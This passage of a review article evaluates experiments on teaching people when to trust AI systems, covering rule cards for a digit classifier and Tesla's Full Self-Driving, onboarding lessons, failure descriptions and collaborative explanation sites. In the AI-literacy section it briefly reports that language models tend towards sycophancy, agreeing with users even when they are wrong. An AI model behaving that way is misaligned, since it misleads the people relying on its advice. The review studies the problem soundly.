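The biggest improvements came when Linja changed the test material. Before Study 2, Linja replaced digits that did not conform to the rules or examples with more relevant ones. Before Study 3, Linja also removed every digit to which more than one rule could apply, along with images that had appeared in both training and the test. Scores rose in every condition, even though removing the repeated images should have made the test harder by preventing students from answering from memory.

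Accuracy rose most for students who had learned the rules. Between Studies 2 and 3, it went up by 8 points without training, 12 with examples, 14 with practice alone, and 19 with the card and practice. The full method's advantage over examples grew from 4 points to 11. The two studies used different students, and Linja had also tidied up the instructions, but the pattern is what we would expect if the new test suited people who knew the rules.

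Such a test is a reasonable way to find out whether students can learn a rule and recognise where it applies, but it doesn't show how useful the rule would be on digits that nobody had selected. For example, according to the counts on the card for zeros with open loops, someone who applied that rule perfectly to all 200 zeros would have been right about 138 of them (78 open and 60 closed), or 69%. The other rules may have been more accurate, but averages of 91% and 92% suggest that the tests contained few exceptions.

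Ordinary forms would be a harder test of the rule's value, because errors on them are much rarer. A clerk who knew nothing about the classifier could predict 89.2% of its readings by assuming that it was always right. To improve on this, a rule for predicting errors must pick out digits that the classifier misreads more than half the time, and the open-loop rule might not do so. If Linja's 200 zeros came from a collection in which the classifier was wrong half the time, the ratio of errors to correct readings was about eight times as high there as in the 89.2% test. Correcting for this would give error rates of about 30% for open zeros and 7 or 8% for closed ones, so the best prediction for an open zero would still be 0.

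The rule would still be worth knowing, since an open zero would be about four times as likely to be misread as a closed one. But it would be more useful for choosing which digits to check than for predicting the classifier's answer. The studies measured only prediction, so they don't show whether the training would help a clerk correct the right digits.

The students took each test immediately after the training for that pair, so the studies also don't show how long the learning lasts. Rotating students between kinds of training may have made the tutorial seem less effective than it was. A student who had just learned that gaps matter in zeros might have looked for gaps in the fours despite receiving no training on them, which would have raised the scores without training. Accuracy also varied significantly between the pairs in all four studies, and the averages above combine the pairs, so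 they could hide one for which the rules helped little.

### Predicting what a Tesla will do

Study 5 was about Tesla's Full Self-Driving system instead of digits. Linja took the rules from 273 statements that drivers posted on social media during the first six weeks of a wider test release that began in October 2021. Two coders sorted the statements by type of problem. The most common was unexpected lane use, which both coders assigned to 71 statements, followed by unexpected stopping or slowing with 43. Excessive timidity had 20.

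Two of the four rules concerned lanes and two concerned timidity:

- On residential roads without painted lines, the car tends to drive down the middle.
- In some other situations, it uses the wrong lane.
- After stopping at a stop sign, it hesitates and may wait for every other vehicle to go, including those that arrived later.
- It also hesitates before committing to a turn.

None of the rules covered unexpected stopping, which includes braking for no apparent reason, although drivers mentioned it about twice as often as timidity. A rule about it would be harder to write if nothing visible on the road precedes the braking. A tutorial built from if-then rules can therefore miss a common failure that doesn't follow a clear rule.

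The 47 participants were licensed drivers with an average age of 20, who had driven a median of 4,000 miles in the past year. About half learned the two lane rules and the rest learned the two timidity rules. All then watched the same 12 test videos, three for each rule. Most of the clips came from recordings that Tesla drivers had put on YouTube. Each clip lasted about 15 to 25 seconds and froze before something happened, and participants wrote a short prediction of what the car would do next. Participants were instructed to predict the car's behavior, not what they would do as the driver.

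Two raters scored the answers against a list of correct and incorrect responses. They agreed on 92% of the answers and settled the other 45 through discussion. Students did significantly better on the rules they had learned than on the rules they had not. Linja describes their scores as "30% higher", which could mean 30 percentage points or a relative increase of 30%. If students got 50% correct on the rules they had not learned, for example, their score on the learned rules would be 80% in the first case and 65% in the second.

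The improvement shows that short training without access to a car can help people anticipate behavior they have never experienced. But Linja again selected the clips to illustrate the rules, and added text and outlines to some of them to point out important details. Some of the gain may also have come from trained students knowing what kind of answer the open questions called for. When asked what will happen next, an untrained student might correctly write that another car will approach, while a trained student knows that the question is about the Tesla's position in the road.

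Linja also claims that the training gives people a general understanding that they can apply to unfamiliar situations. Study 5 tested students on new examples of the rules they had learned, which is a limited form of transfer. It didn't test whether learning two rules improved predictions about anything else, because the other two rules served as the comparison. That would have required a group with no training. If learning about lanes helps students predict hesitation at stop signs, students who learned about lanes should do better than the untrained group on the stop-sign clips.

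The explanation on each card might affect how well a rule transfers. Linja's card offers a guess, that the car drives down the middle of an unmarked road because it mistakes the kerbs for the edges of its lane. If the guess is wrong, it could still help students with roads like those in the clips, but might lead them to expect the car to drive better on a road without kerbs. The self-driving-car company Motional describes a different approach, developed with researchers at MIT, in which software generates explanations that the company calls "causally faithful". Motional says the team used it in a real car on a test track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with an experienced safety operator in the driver's seat. A driver given constant explanations may pay less attention to the road than one who learned a rule beforehand.

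### Did the loss of trust make sense?

The students completed a trust questionnaire before the training, after it, and after the test. The questionnaire had 19 statements on topics such as the system's reliability, how well the students understood the system, and its developers' intentions. The table gives the average ratings, overall and for each group of statements.

| Trust rating | Before training | After training | After test |
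|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.07 | 2.87 | 2.70 |
| Reliability and competence | 3.10 | 2.73 | 2.55 |
| Understanding and predictability | 3.11 | 3.23 | 2.99 |
| Familiarity | 2.77 | 2.36 | 2.22 |
| Trust in the automation | 3.19 | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Developers' intentions | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.47 |
| General willingness to trust automation | 2.77 | 2.59 | 2.47 |

Overall trust fell by a statistically significant 12%. The dissertation describes a questionnaire with a five-point scale but gives the results on a scale from 1 to 6, so it isn't clear whether students' initial trust was slightly above or below the midpoint.

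A decline was probably justified, because the students had never supervised such a car and had learned in training that it might drive in the path of oncoming traffic. The ratings also suggest that they were reconsidering what the system could do rather than simply turning against the technology. Their ratings of its reliability fell by 0.55 points, while their ratings of its developers' intentions and their general willingness to trust automation did not change significantly.

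But the size of the decline is impossible to judge, because Linja had no measured failure rates to compare with the students' trust. The students learned the circumstances in which the system fails, but the cards' traffic lights gave only a rough idea of how often it does. People seem to respond strongly to the frequency of errors they see. In the experiments in *Play MNIST For Me!*, trust fell once the digit classifier's error rate exceeded about 4%. A dozen short clips chosen to illustrate four problems and their exceptions show failures far more often than a dozen ordinary drives would, so the students may have thought the car was worse than it was.

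Trust fell by 0.20 points during the training and by another 0.17 during the test, so the training did not account for all of the decline. The test covered two rules that each student had not learned, and in interviews some students said they felt unprepared for those questions. Their ratings of how well they understood the system rose slightly after the training, then dropped below the starting level after the test. As with the illusion of explanatory depth, students may have realized during the test how little they knew. Realizing this could be useful to a new driver, who will meet many situations that no rule card covers. But the declines during the test could also reflect annoyance at being tested unexpectedly, and no group took the test without training, which would have helped tell these explanations apart.

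Trust did not fall more among the students who predicted best, though perhaps it should have if the cause was a better understanding of the system's failures. During the training, it fell from 3.03 to 2.99 among students with above-average test scores and from 3.11 to 2.75 among the others, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. The ratings also did not differ significantly between students who had learned the lane rules and those who had learned the timidity rules, even though driving in the oncoming lane is far more dangerous than waiting too long at a stop sign.

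Interviews with 13 of the students suggest why a single trust score is hard to interpret. Five said the training made them less likely to buy a car with the system, four said more likely, and four said it made no difference. When asked what they had learned, the students mentioned the car's caution ten times, and some called it overprotective. Someone who learns this from the stop-sign clips could become too relaxed on a residential street, where the same car may be in the wrong half of the road. Appropriate trust would mean watching the car closely on unmarked roads and intervening less at stop signs. To find out whether students had learned this distinction, Linja would have had to ask about trust in each situation separately, or ask students to press a button when they would take over and then compare the button presses with what the car did.

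Later evidence can't settle the question either, because Tesla has since replaced the software that the students learned about. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, a senior Tesla engineer describes the current system as a single "end-to-end" neural network, unlike systems with separate parts for perception, planning and control. A rule drawn from drivers' complaints in 2021 may no longer hold for this system, and the explanation about kerbs is even less certain to apply.

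The newer versions seem to fail less often, but the trust this creates makes them harder to supervise. In *Tesla FSD Works Well Most of the Time*, Teague describes a test in which the research firm AMCI drove a 2024 Tesla for more than 1,000 miles. The system worked almost flawlessly in most situations, which gave drivers a confidence that could cause serious problems when it failed. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety case for approval in Europe, claims that the supervised system is at least as safe as the alternatives by several measures. It separates the results by type of road, including local access roads, but the figures are the manufacturer's own. Drivers could not use even a reliable collision rate to predict where the car will make mistakes, so a tutorial for the current versions would need new observations of the car's behavior.

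### The need for independent tests

No journal version or replication of the five studies seems to have appeared. The analysis of drivers' posts, which Linja, Mueller and a colleague published in a journal in 2022, supports the choice of topics for the Tesla rules but doesn't show that the training works. All the evidence on Explicit Rule Learning therefore comes from the person who developed it, working with students from one university. Linja plans to try the method with more kinds of system and suggests testing it on users with different levels of experience.

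Researchers replicating the study with working drivers would also have to persuade them to take part. According to the AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), earlier research shows that formal instruction improves people's understanding of these systems, but most drivers neither seek nor receive it and learn mainly by trial and error. Linja's students received course credit for taking part and had to spend at least a minute on each card. A driver who has just bought a car might glance at the same card and put it away.

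## Experiments on other kinds of user training

Research groups not involved in Linja's dissertation have also trained people to use AI systems. Some of their lessons cover AI in general, some describe how a particular system behaves, and some give rules for when to follow it. The evidence so far is better for the more specific lessons, but none has worked on every task.

### Lessons about AI in general

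People could take a general lesson about AI once and apply it to every system they use. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied how such lessons affect non-experts. *Knowing About Knowing* cites this work as evidence that AI literacy plays an important part in trust and reliance. But a general lesson could also cause under-reliance, because it doesn't tell people which outputs to doubt.

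In a more recent experiment, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model going through training, and 133 others formed a control group. The trained group rated their own AI literacy a little over half a standard deviation higher than the control group did (55.2 against 51.4). Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the training and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it. The researchers suggest trust fell because the material for both groups discussed AI's limitations. If so, hearing about limitations may lower trust whether or not people can tell when those limitations apply. Neither rating measures whether people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

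People who use a language model also influence its advice. These models tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when the users are mistaken. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked options in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after a lesson on writing prompts, which was either general or focused on sycophancy. The training made the assistant less likely to copy people's incorrect rankings, which improved its advice, but it did not stop their errors from spreading. Both groups had a lesson, so practice may explain any improvement they shared.

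Because language models can be sycophantic, their users may need to learn how to ask for advice as well as when to follow it. When a digit classifier agrees with the clerk, that is evidence that the clerk is right, because the classifier reads the digit without knowing the clerk's opinion. An assistant's agreement is much weaker evidence if it has already seen the user's answer.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends AI-literacy lessons but questions whether the usual performance figures mean much to ordinary users. Few people would know what to do with a model's score of 85% on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. The article proposes simpler summaries and reports on how a model is likely to behave, which would make the lessons more specific to the system each person uses.

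### Teaching people the patterns a model has learned

Sometimes a model has learned something about the task that its users don't know. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them genuine and half written by people who had only imagined a stay. A simple text classifier judged 86.3% of the test reviews correctly. One of its clues that a review was fake was the word "Chicago", because people who invent a stay are more likely to name the city than specific places in it. People are poor at this task, so they could improve their judgement by learning the classifier's patterns. The clerk has less to gain from learning a model's patterns, since most people already read digits well.

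Lai and colleagues ran three online experiments, each with 480 people who judged 20 reviews. In the first, participants took one of five tutorials or none, then judged the reviews without AI help. One tutorial gave guidelines from research papers, such as that deceptive reviews contain more superlatives. Three others showed ten reviews with the influential words highlighted, and the fifth combined guidelines with examples. Accuracy after the tutorials was only about 60%, and the differences between conditions accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's scores.

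Only the guidelines and a set of randomly chosen examples did significantly better than no training. Participants preferred the combined tutorial, which 90% of them called useful, but its advantage over no training was not significant (p = 0.10). Significantly fewer found the random examples useful. As in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people's preferences did not reliably match what helped them.

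In the second experiment, all participants took the combined tutorial but received different amounts of AI help. Colouring words green if they suggested a genuine review and red if they suggested a deceptive one raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the classifier's verdict did not raise accuracy significantly further, even when participants were told that the classifier was right about 86% of the time. They would have scored about 86% by accepting every verdict, so they still relied on the classifier far too little after the training. Only 26 of the 320 people who saw the coloured words outperformed the classifier.

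All ten examples in the tutorial happened to be reviews that the classifier had judged correctly. Participants therefore had no chance to learn where it fails, and seeing it get all ten right didn't persuade them to follow its predictions. Lai and colleagues think the tutorials failed to establish proper trust, and recommend teaching a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

The third experiment compared trained and untrained people who saw the same highlighted words. Training significantly improved accuracy, so a tutorial can help people use machine-generated explanations. But participants did not see the classifier's verdicts, so the experiment could not measure whether they followed the correct ones. The simple classifier's highlights also helped people more than those from BERT, a neural network that was more accurate than the simple classifier and was right 90.9% of the time.

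Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest why people learned so little from the examples. All 12 who had seen examples were confused about why the highlighted words indicated a deceptive or genuine review, and seven resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Rule cards like Linja's, which give a possible reason for each rule, might have helped. The four students who had only the guidelines found them too numerous to remember, and participants wanted to consult them while judging the reviews.

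### Describing where a system fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how accurate an AI system was on certain kinds of cases. The descriptions appeared next to the cases they concerned, so they served as reminders during the task rather than as a lesson beforehand.

Cabrera and colleagues had 225 participants judge hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Each task had three groups of 25 people. One group had no AI help, another saw the AI's answers, and the third also saw a description whenever a case belonged to one of two categories where the AI often erred. For the birds, one category was two similar species of wren and the other was two similar species of woodpecker. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. Out of 30 cases, it was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones, two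 of the five in one troublesome category and one of the five in the other. They told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of these cases.

On the reviews and the birds, people who had the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people without AI. Comparing them with people who had the same AI but no descriptions isolates the effect of the descriptions, but that overall difference was not significant on any task. The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart by themselves but did worse when they saw only the AI's answer, and the descriptions prevented this drop.

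On the satellite images, people scored about 90% without help and caught many of the AI's errors unprompted, which left little room for improvement. On the reviews, the descriptions did not improve accuracy in the categories they covered. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A review is either genuine or deceptive, so if the AI's verdict has a 20% chance of being right, the opposite verdict has an 80% chance. Someone who reversed the AI's verdict in both troublesome categories and accepted the rest would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. The AI got 22 right, and participants averaged fewer. Telling them to choose the opposite answer in those categories might have helped more than giving them a percentage did.

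Cabrera and colleagues also argue that the descriptions made people more willing to follow the AI on ordinary cases. This is plausible, because a warning about certain cases suggests that the others are safer. But they do not report a significant difference on these cases between people who saw the descriptions and people who saw only the AI's answers. The two groups' ratings of trust, helpfulness and willingness to use the AI again did not differ significantly either.

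### Onboarding that teaches when to follow the AI

Cabrera and colleagues knew where their AI would fail because they had simulated it. With a real system, someone has to find the failures before training users. MIT News notes that experts often write training materials for one specific use, which makes this kind of training hard to scale up. Users can't be relied on to find the pattern themselves. In an earlier experiment by Hussein Mozannar and two colleagues, only half the participants accurately described where a simulated AI was weak or strong. Those who did made significantly better decisions, though they may have been more able to begin with.

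In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and a larger group therefore use software to find the lessons and put them into words. They first record how people do the task alone and when they choose to use the AI. The software turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. It then looks for regions of the data, meaning clusters of similar cases, where people's habits lead to mistakes. For each region it considers two pieces of advice, to use the AI's answer or to ignore it:

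gain = errors people make in the region now − errors they would make by following the advice

Suppose people make 30 errors on 100 images of roads at night, and the AI alone would make 14. The advice to use the AI then has a gain of 16. The software looks for regions where the gain is large enough, the size is within set limits, and most cases call for the same advice. It starts from people's mistakes, whereas Linja started from the classifier's. If a clerk already checks every 6 with an open top, a lesson about them has no gain, no matter how often the classifier misreads open zeros.

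Next, a language model receives descriptions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside, and drafts a description of the region. The software then looks for counterexamples, which are cases outside the region that fit the draft and cases inside that don't, and the language model uses them to revise the draft. In one example, the region consisted of highways at night with no cars. The first draft mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the absence of traffic. After two revisions based on counterexamples such as a busy city street, the description specified an uncongested highway.

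Users begin their training with some practice and a card about the AI. For the road images, the card gave an average accuracy of 78% for the AI and 72% for people. The second figure could be as useful as the first, because *Knowing About Knowing* reports that overestimating one's own competence can hinder appropriate reliance. Each lesson then presents a case from one region:

1. The user answers with the AI's output on the screen.
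2. The user finds out whether that answer and the AI's answer were correct.
3. The user reads the region's description and the advice, learns how accurate people and the AI are there, and can look through more examples.

At the end, users repeat the lessons that they answered incorrectly.

The regions may be wrong. Mozannar and colleagues tested the software on simulated people and AI systems whose true regions they knew. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the true regions, the regions the software found scored 0.02 for road images and 0.17 for exam questions. A language model can write a convincing description of a poor region, so a person who knows the task should check the lessons before anyone takes them.

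### Results of the onboarding experiments

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, with help from a neural network that gave an answer, a confidence score and a box around any light it detected. In the other, people answered MMLU exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. In some conditions, participants also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI whenever a case fell within one of the regions.

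| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions | "Use AI" button pressed (traffic lights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% | – |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% | 16.5% |
| With recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% | 21.4% |
| With simpler lessons | 80.4% | – | 24.4% |
| With full lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% | 25.5% |
| With full lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% | 66.5% |

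On the traffic lights, the full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points over using the AI without them (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People also spent 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8. Everyone had read the card about the AI, so the gain was in addition to anything they had learned from it.

The evidence that the gain came from the content of the lessons is weaker. People who took the simpler lessons practised on regions from a different algorithm and received feedback, but no descriptions or advice. They did not score significantly higher than people without lessons, so Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the full lessons gave people useful insights beyond familiarity with the task. But people who took the full lessons scored only 2.2 points higher than those who took the simpler ones, with a standard error of about 1.9, so practice and feedback could account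 for much of the benefit.

The button is also a crude measure of reliance, because it doesn't count people who saw the AI's answer and then chose the same one themselves. The results don't show how often people followed the AI when it was right and how often they followed it when it was wrong.

The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's explanations often included statements of uncertainty, so people may already have known when to think harder. The AI was also 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so people without lessons would do well if they usually accepted its answers.

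The evidence that recommendations harm untrained people is weak. On the exam questions, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.8% with recommendations but no lessons, and people took about six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues describe this as a negative effect, but it was not significant after the same correction (p = 0.101). On the traffic lights, people with recommendations alone scored higher than people without them, though this difference was not significant either.

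The evidence that recommendations help trained people is no better. Adding them to the traffic-light lessons raised use of the button for accepting the AI's answers from 25.5% to 66.5%, but average accuracy fell from 82.6% to 79.9%.

### Lessons that make people too suspicious

Looking for an AI system's errors can teach people that it makes mistakes without teaching them when it is likely to be wrong. *To Err Is AI!* (Bharos, 2022) tested, in an experiment with 234 people, whether practice at debugging an AI system would lead to more appropriate reliance. The practice did not have this effect, and people relied on the AI less afterwards, possibly because they saw its weaknesses so early.

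Cabrera's participants also learned about serious failures, but they did not rate the AI significantly lower than people who saw no descriptions. The descriptions tied the failures to particular cases, which may have preserved participants' trust in the AI on other cases. The two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this, but the possibility is still a good reason for a tutorial to show where a system's errors stop, as the boundary on Linja's rule cards does.

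### When knowing about a failure is enough

A warning improves a decision only if the user can do better than the AI on the cases it covers. Overriding the AI there pays when

h > m

where h is the user's chance of being right without the AI's answer and m is the AI's chance of being right. On the woodpeckers h was higher, so it was enough to tell people about the failure. On the exam questions m was usually higher, and a user made suspicious of the AI could easily have done worse.

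General lessons about AI give the user neither m nor h. A description of a system's failures gives m for certain cases but leaves the user to judge h, which people often overestimate. The onboarding rules are based on a comparison of m and h, made in advance from records of how people and the AI performed. This may be why onboarding produced the only significant overall gain over using the same AI's answers without the intervention. The evidence that rules work better is still tentative, because the gain appeared on only one of two tasks and no experiment compared groups given each of the three kinds of lesson for the same system.

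In the clerk's job, h is close to 1 whenever the writing is legible, so a description of the digits that the classifier misreads should be enough. Someone judging hotel reviews needs a rule for what to do. The participants in these experiments were mostly online workers who handled 15 to 30 cases per condition. A clerk who processes hundreds of forms a day would have more chances to learn from experience, but more reason to stop checking.

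## Collaborative explanation among users

Mamun and colleagues proposed collaborative explainable AI (CXAI) in 2021 because people piece together explanations of the systems they use, then often lose them by not sharing them. For example, a clerk who types hundreds of forms a day will eventually notice mistakes that no tutorial mentions, and a colleague may have worked out the cause of one a month earlier. A CXAI site resembles Stack Exchange, a network of websites where people ask questions, answer other people's and vote on the answers, except that every entry is about the behavior of an AI system.

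### How the site works

When an AI output surprises a user, they post a question or an observation, other users comment on it, and the site files the entry where people with the same problem can find it. *Investigating the Impact of Online Human Collaboration in Explanation of AI Systems* (Mamun, 2021), a master's thesis that Mueller supervised, describes a working version.

Most of its features are standard for a question-and-answer site. Users can add keywords to a post, attach references that help readers understand it, and offer a bounty, a reward for a good answer. The less usual feature is a list of topics, which Mamun took from Mueller and colleagues' 2019 literature review. Contributors choose one or more topics for each post to show later readers its purpose. The posts in the right-hand column are invented.

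| Group | Topics | A post about the digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | What does it achieve? What can't it do? | "It can't read two digits that touch." |
| Surprises and mysteries | Why did it do that? Why didn't it do x? | "Why did this zero come out as a 6?" |
| Tricks and discoveries | Here's a trick I discovered. Here's something that surprised me. How can I help it do better? | "Faint forms come out better if you scan them again with more contrast." |
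| Traps | What do I do if it gets something wrong? What do I have to look out for? What do I do if I do not trust what it did? How can it fool me? | "A 6 with a tail may be a zero." |

Two test users tried an early version filled with dummy entries, thinking aloud as they searched. They looked for answers in the posts and ignored the comments, so Mamun changed the search results to show relevant comments next to each post. This matters because the correction to a mistaken post may well be in a comment.

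Mamun then gathered real entries from a group of participants about an image classifier that labeled photographs of tools, such as a flashlight. Each tool appeared in ten versions, for example inside a leafy frame or as a sketch. A program called the AI Database Browser showed the classifier's labels for each picture, its confidence in each label and whether the label was correct. The participants looked through these results and posted what they noticed, mainly how the classifier handled the altered pictures, where it fell short and how to get a correct label out of it. They also commented on each other's posts.

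A second group looked through the same results and listed its observations in a spreadsheet. The two sets of records matched except on one or two points, and Mamun concludes that the site contained the necessary information about the classifier. The match suggests that the observations were more than one group's impressions. But both groups saw the same pictures, so they could have missed the same things.

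### From a surprising 6 to a usable entry

For example, a clerk might find that the classifier has read a zero in a postcode as a 6. The clerk posts the scanned digit, asks why this happened, files the post under "Why did it do that?" and adds the keywords "zero" and "six".

A colleague comments that the classifier can't read thick pen. Someone else posts three zeros in thick pen that it read correctly. A third clerk notices that the misread zeros tend to have a tail at the top of the loop, and posts four examples. This is a better explanation, but a clerk who stopped reading here might start changing every 6 with a tail to a 0.

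Somebody still has to count. The third clerk goes through last week's forms, picks out the first 40 digits with tails that the classifier read as 6, and finds that 12 of them were really zeros. The first clerk then rewrites the post:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Topic | What do I have to look out for? |
| Keywords | zero, six, tail |
| Observation | The classifier may read a zero with a tail as a 6. Of 40 digits with tails that it read as 6, 12 were zeros. |
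| What to do | If a 6 has a tail, look at the form. Most of these sixes are genuine, so don't change one without looking. |
| References | Scans of all 40 digits, sorted into zeros and sixes |
| Comment | Thick pens don't explain it. Here are three thick zeros that it read correctly. |
| Software version | The one installed in March |

A clerk who joins the office in the autumn can search for "six" and learn this before seeing a misread zero. The topic, keywords, references and comment correspond to features of Mamun's site. The rows for what to do and for the software version are additions, and the version row becomes important when someone updates the classifier.

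### Explaining to each other or talking to the machine

Some research on "social" or "collaborative" explanation concerns a conversation between one user and the machine. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) argues that researchers building explainable systems should draw on findings from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Such a system might let the clerk ask why a digit came out as a 6 and then why it wasn't a 0. The machine would still answer, whereas on a CXAI site the answers come from other people who have watched the machine work. In *XAI for Group-AI Interaction*, Naiseh, Webb and colleagues use "collaborative" in a third sense, to describe explanations meant for a group of people working with an AI system.

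A machine's account of itself can draw on computations that no clerk has access to, but the clerk may be unable to check it. Anyone with a pile of forms can test a colleague's claim about tails, which could easily be wrong. If contributors paste a chatbot's guesses into the site, readers will mistake them for a colleague's observations.

### What the users wrote

Mamun examined the entries before testing them on anyone else. Raters divided 43 explanations into 95 statements, then coded each statement for accuracy, scope and type.

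Two raters compared 79 of the statements with the classifier's results, leaving out opinions and other statements they couldn't check. Both judged 66 (84%) correct and one incorrect, and at least one rater judged each of the other 12 partly correct. To make sure that the raters weren't accepting anything plausible, Mamun mixed in 18 statements that were true only of a different classifier. The raters judged one of these correct, 11 incorrect and six partly correct.

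This is a good record for people who were new to the system. But the contributors had unusually good information because the browser marked each label as right or wrong. The clerk's screen shows only a 6, not whether it is correct, and people can't post an error to the site if they haven't noticed it.

Most statements described what the classifier does. Both raters put 69 of the 95 statements in this category and only nine in the category of explaining why. Contributors could see what surprised them but not what had caused it, yet they often chose a "why" topic. They filed 28 statements under "Why did it do that?" and 32 under "Why didn't it do x?", with some statements under several topics. The two raters made 120 judgments about these statements, and only 13 were that the statement answered a "why" question.

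They also rarely wrote about what to do next. Four statements appeared under "What do I do if it gets something wrong?" and none under "What do I do if I do not trust what it did?", the topic closest to the clerk's daily decision. The statements that the raters classed as opinions helped fill this gap because they tended to be advice on how to use or improve the classifier. Deleting opinions to keep a site factual would therefore remove some of its most practical content.

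The entries' strength was their broad scope. Raters coded 64 of the 79 statements as covering many pictures of several tools or more than one kind of alteration, although they agreed on the exact scope of only 59. One contributor noticed that the classifier tended to mistake tools for plants when the frame touched or nearly touched the object. Another found that when the classifier got a picture with a blue frame wrong, it had usually got the original wrong too, so the frame did not consistently cause errors.

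A heat map could have highlighted the leaves in one picture. It couldn't have shown that their distance from the tool seemed to matter, or that the blue frame was mostly harmless, because both observations depend on comparing pictures. Those observations also help a user predict how the classifier will handle the next picture. But the heat map would have come from the classifier's own computations, and it might have helped contributors test their ideas about the leaves.

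The entries were also fairly easy to read. A standard formula based on word and sentence length put them at about a US sixth-grade reading level, compared with between eighth and ninth grade for ten Stack Exchange texts on deep learning.

### Did the entries help other people?

In Mamun's first experiment, 69 undergraduates at Michigan Technological University answered ten multiple-choice questions about how the tool classifier would perform on certain tools in certain conditions. About half of them could consult the CXAI site. The others used the AI Database Browser, which let them look up the classifier's results themselves. All had watched a training video on their aid, and they had no time limit. Most questions used new pictures of the tools.

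The students with the site got 65% of the questions right and those with the browser got 54%, a significant difference (p = 0.03), and both groups took about the same time. The students therefore learned more from other people's summaries than from the raw results, although the comparison doesn't count the time contributors spent writing the summaries.

Students with the site also reported guessing more often, on 14% of their answers compared with 5%. Mamun suggests that some of them had trouble finding the relevant entry, or found the browser easier to use. Among answers for which students had used their aid, the site's advantage grew to 73% compared with 55%. (The thesis gives p = 0.003 for this difference, but its test statistic, t = 2.22, corresponds to about 0.03.) This comparison probably overstates the site's advantage, because if students guessed when they couldn't find an entry,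 leaving out the guesses removes questions on which the site didn't help them.

Mamun acknowledges that the setting was favourable because both aids contained the answer to every question. A real site will have gaps, and the experiment can't show whether users would then guess or apply an entry that doesn't quite fit.

In the second experiment, another 43 undergraduates imagined a hardware store that used the classifier and had to explain its decisions to customers. Each student saw explanations from both aids, alternating over eight questions, and rated them on seven-point scales for satisfaction, sufficiency, completeness and trust. The entries from the site scored significantly higher on all four, by about a third to two-fifths of a standard deviation. However, the students saw every entry that a search of the site turned up, but only three examples per question from the browser, which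 researchers had picked as the best. The entries may have seemed more complete partly because there were more of them.

*Assessing Satisfaction in and Understanding of a Collaborative Explainable AI (Cxai) System* (Mamun, Alam and colleagues, 2022) also reports two experiments in which access to users' explanations improved understanding and satisfaction. The two experiments in the thesis were being prepared for publication, so these are probably the same ones and shouldn't count as a replication.

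Neither thesis experiment measured reliance. The students answered questions about the classifier and rated explanations, but never had to accept or override a label. The trust rating in the second experiment measured trust in the explanations, not in the classifier. A clerk might completely trust a colleague's post about tails and trust the classifier less because of it.

Mamun hoped to try the site next with professional users such as radiologists, in less ideal conditions. *Beyond Algorithms*, by Mamun, Novak and Salwei, extends CXAI and cognitive tutorials to clinicians, patients and caregivers. It draws on qualitative research and offers two short vignettes and a design guide, which could help someone plan such a trial but can't replace one.

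### What drivers wrote about their Teslas

Contributors to the CXAI site wrote at researchers' request. In *When Self-Driving Fails*, Linja, Mamun and Mueller (2022) instead studied what users write unprompted. They collected 1,257 social-media posts about Tesla's Full Self-Driving system and kept 196 that dealt with its problems (101 opening posts and 95 replies). The rules for Linja's driving tutorial came from these posts.

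As on the CXAI site, users mostly described what the system did. Two coders independently classed 111 of the 196 posts as observations of the car's behavior. Both coders judged that 38 posts (19%) resolved a problem, and at least one judged that 60 (31%) did. The definition of a resolution was generous and included a workaround, a reason for the problem or a decision to stop using the feature. For instance, one user suggested switching off the car's sentry mode to avoid a conflict between Full Self-Driving and Autopilot, Tesla's older system.

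The replies helped users in some of the same ways as the thick-pen comment in the clerk's office. One commenter asked which driving profile another driver had selected, since drivers can set the car to drive more or less assertively. Another objected that an account of how the car turned did not match their own experience. Both coders found agreement or acknowledgement in 23 posts and a shared experience in 21. Such replies help a driver find out whether a fault is common or specific to one car.

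Both coders found frustration or anger with the system in 96 posts, almost half. Linja and colleagues suggest that anger motivates drivers to report problems. This may be true, but they looked for problems and excluded posts that contained only praise, which makes anger look more common than it was.

Drivers also complained about behavior that was legal but unlike a human driver's. One objected that the car turned left too tightly and crowded another car. Linja and colleagues suspect that even the most common complaint, about lane use, seldom concerned a real safety problem, though some drivers took over to avoid a possible collision. A forum can therefore warn drivers that the car will behave unexpectedly at a certain kind of junction without showing how dangerous the behavior is.

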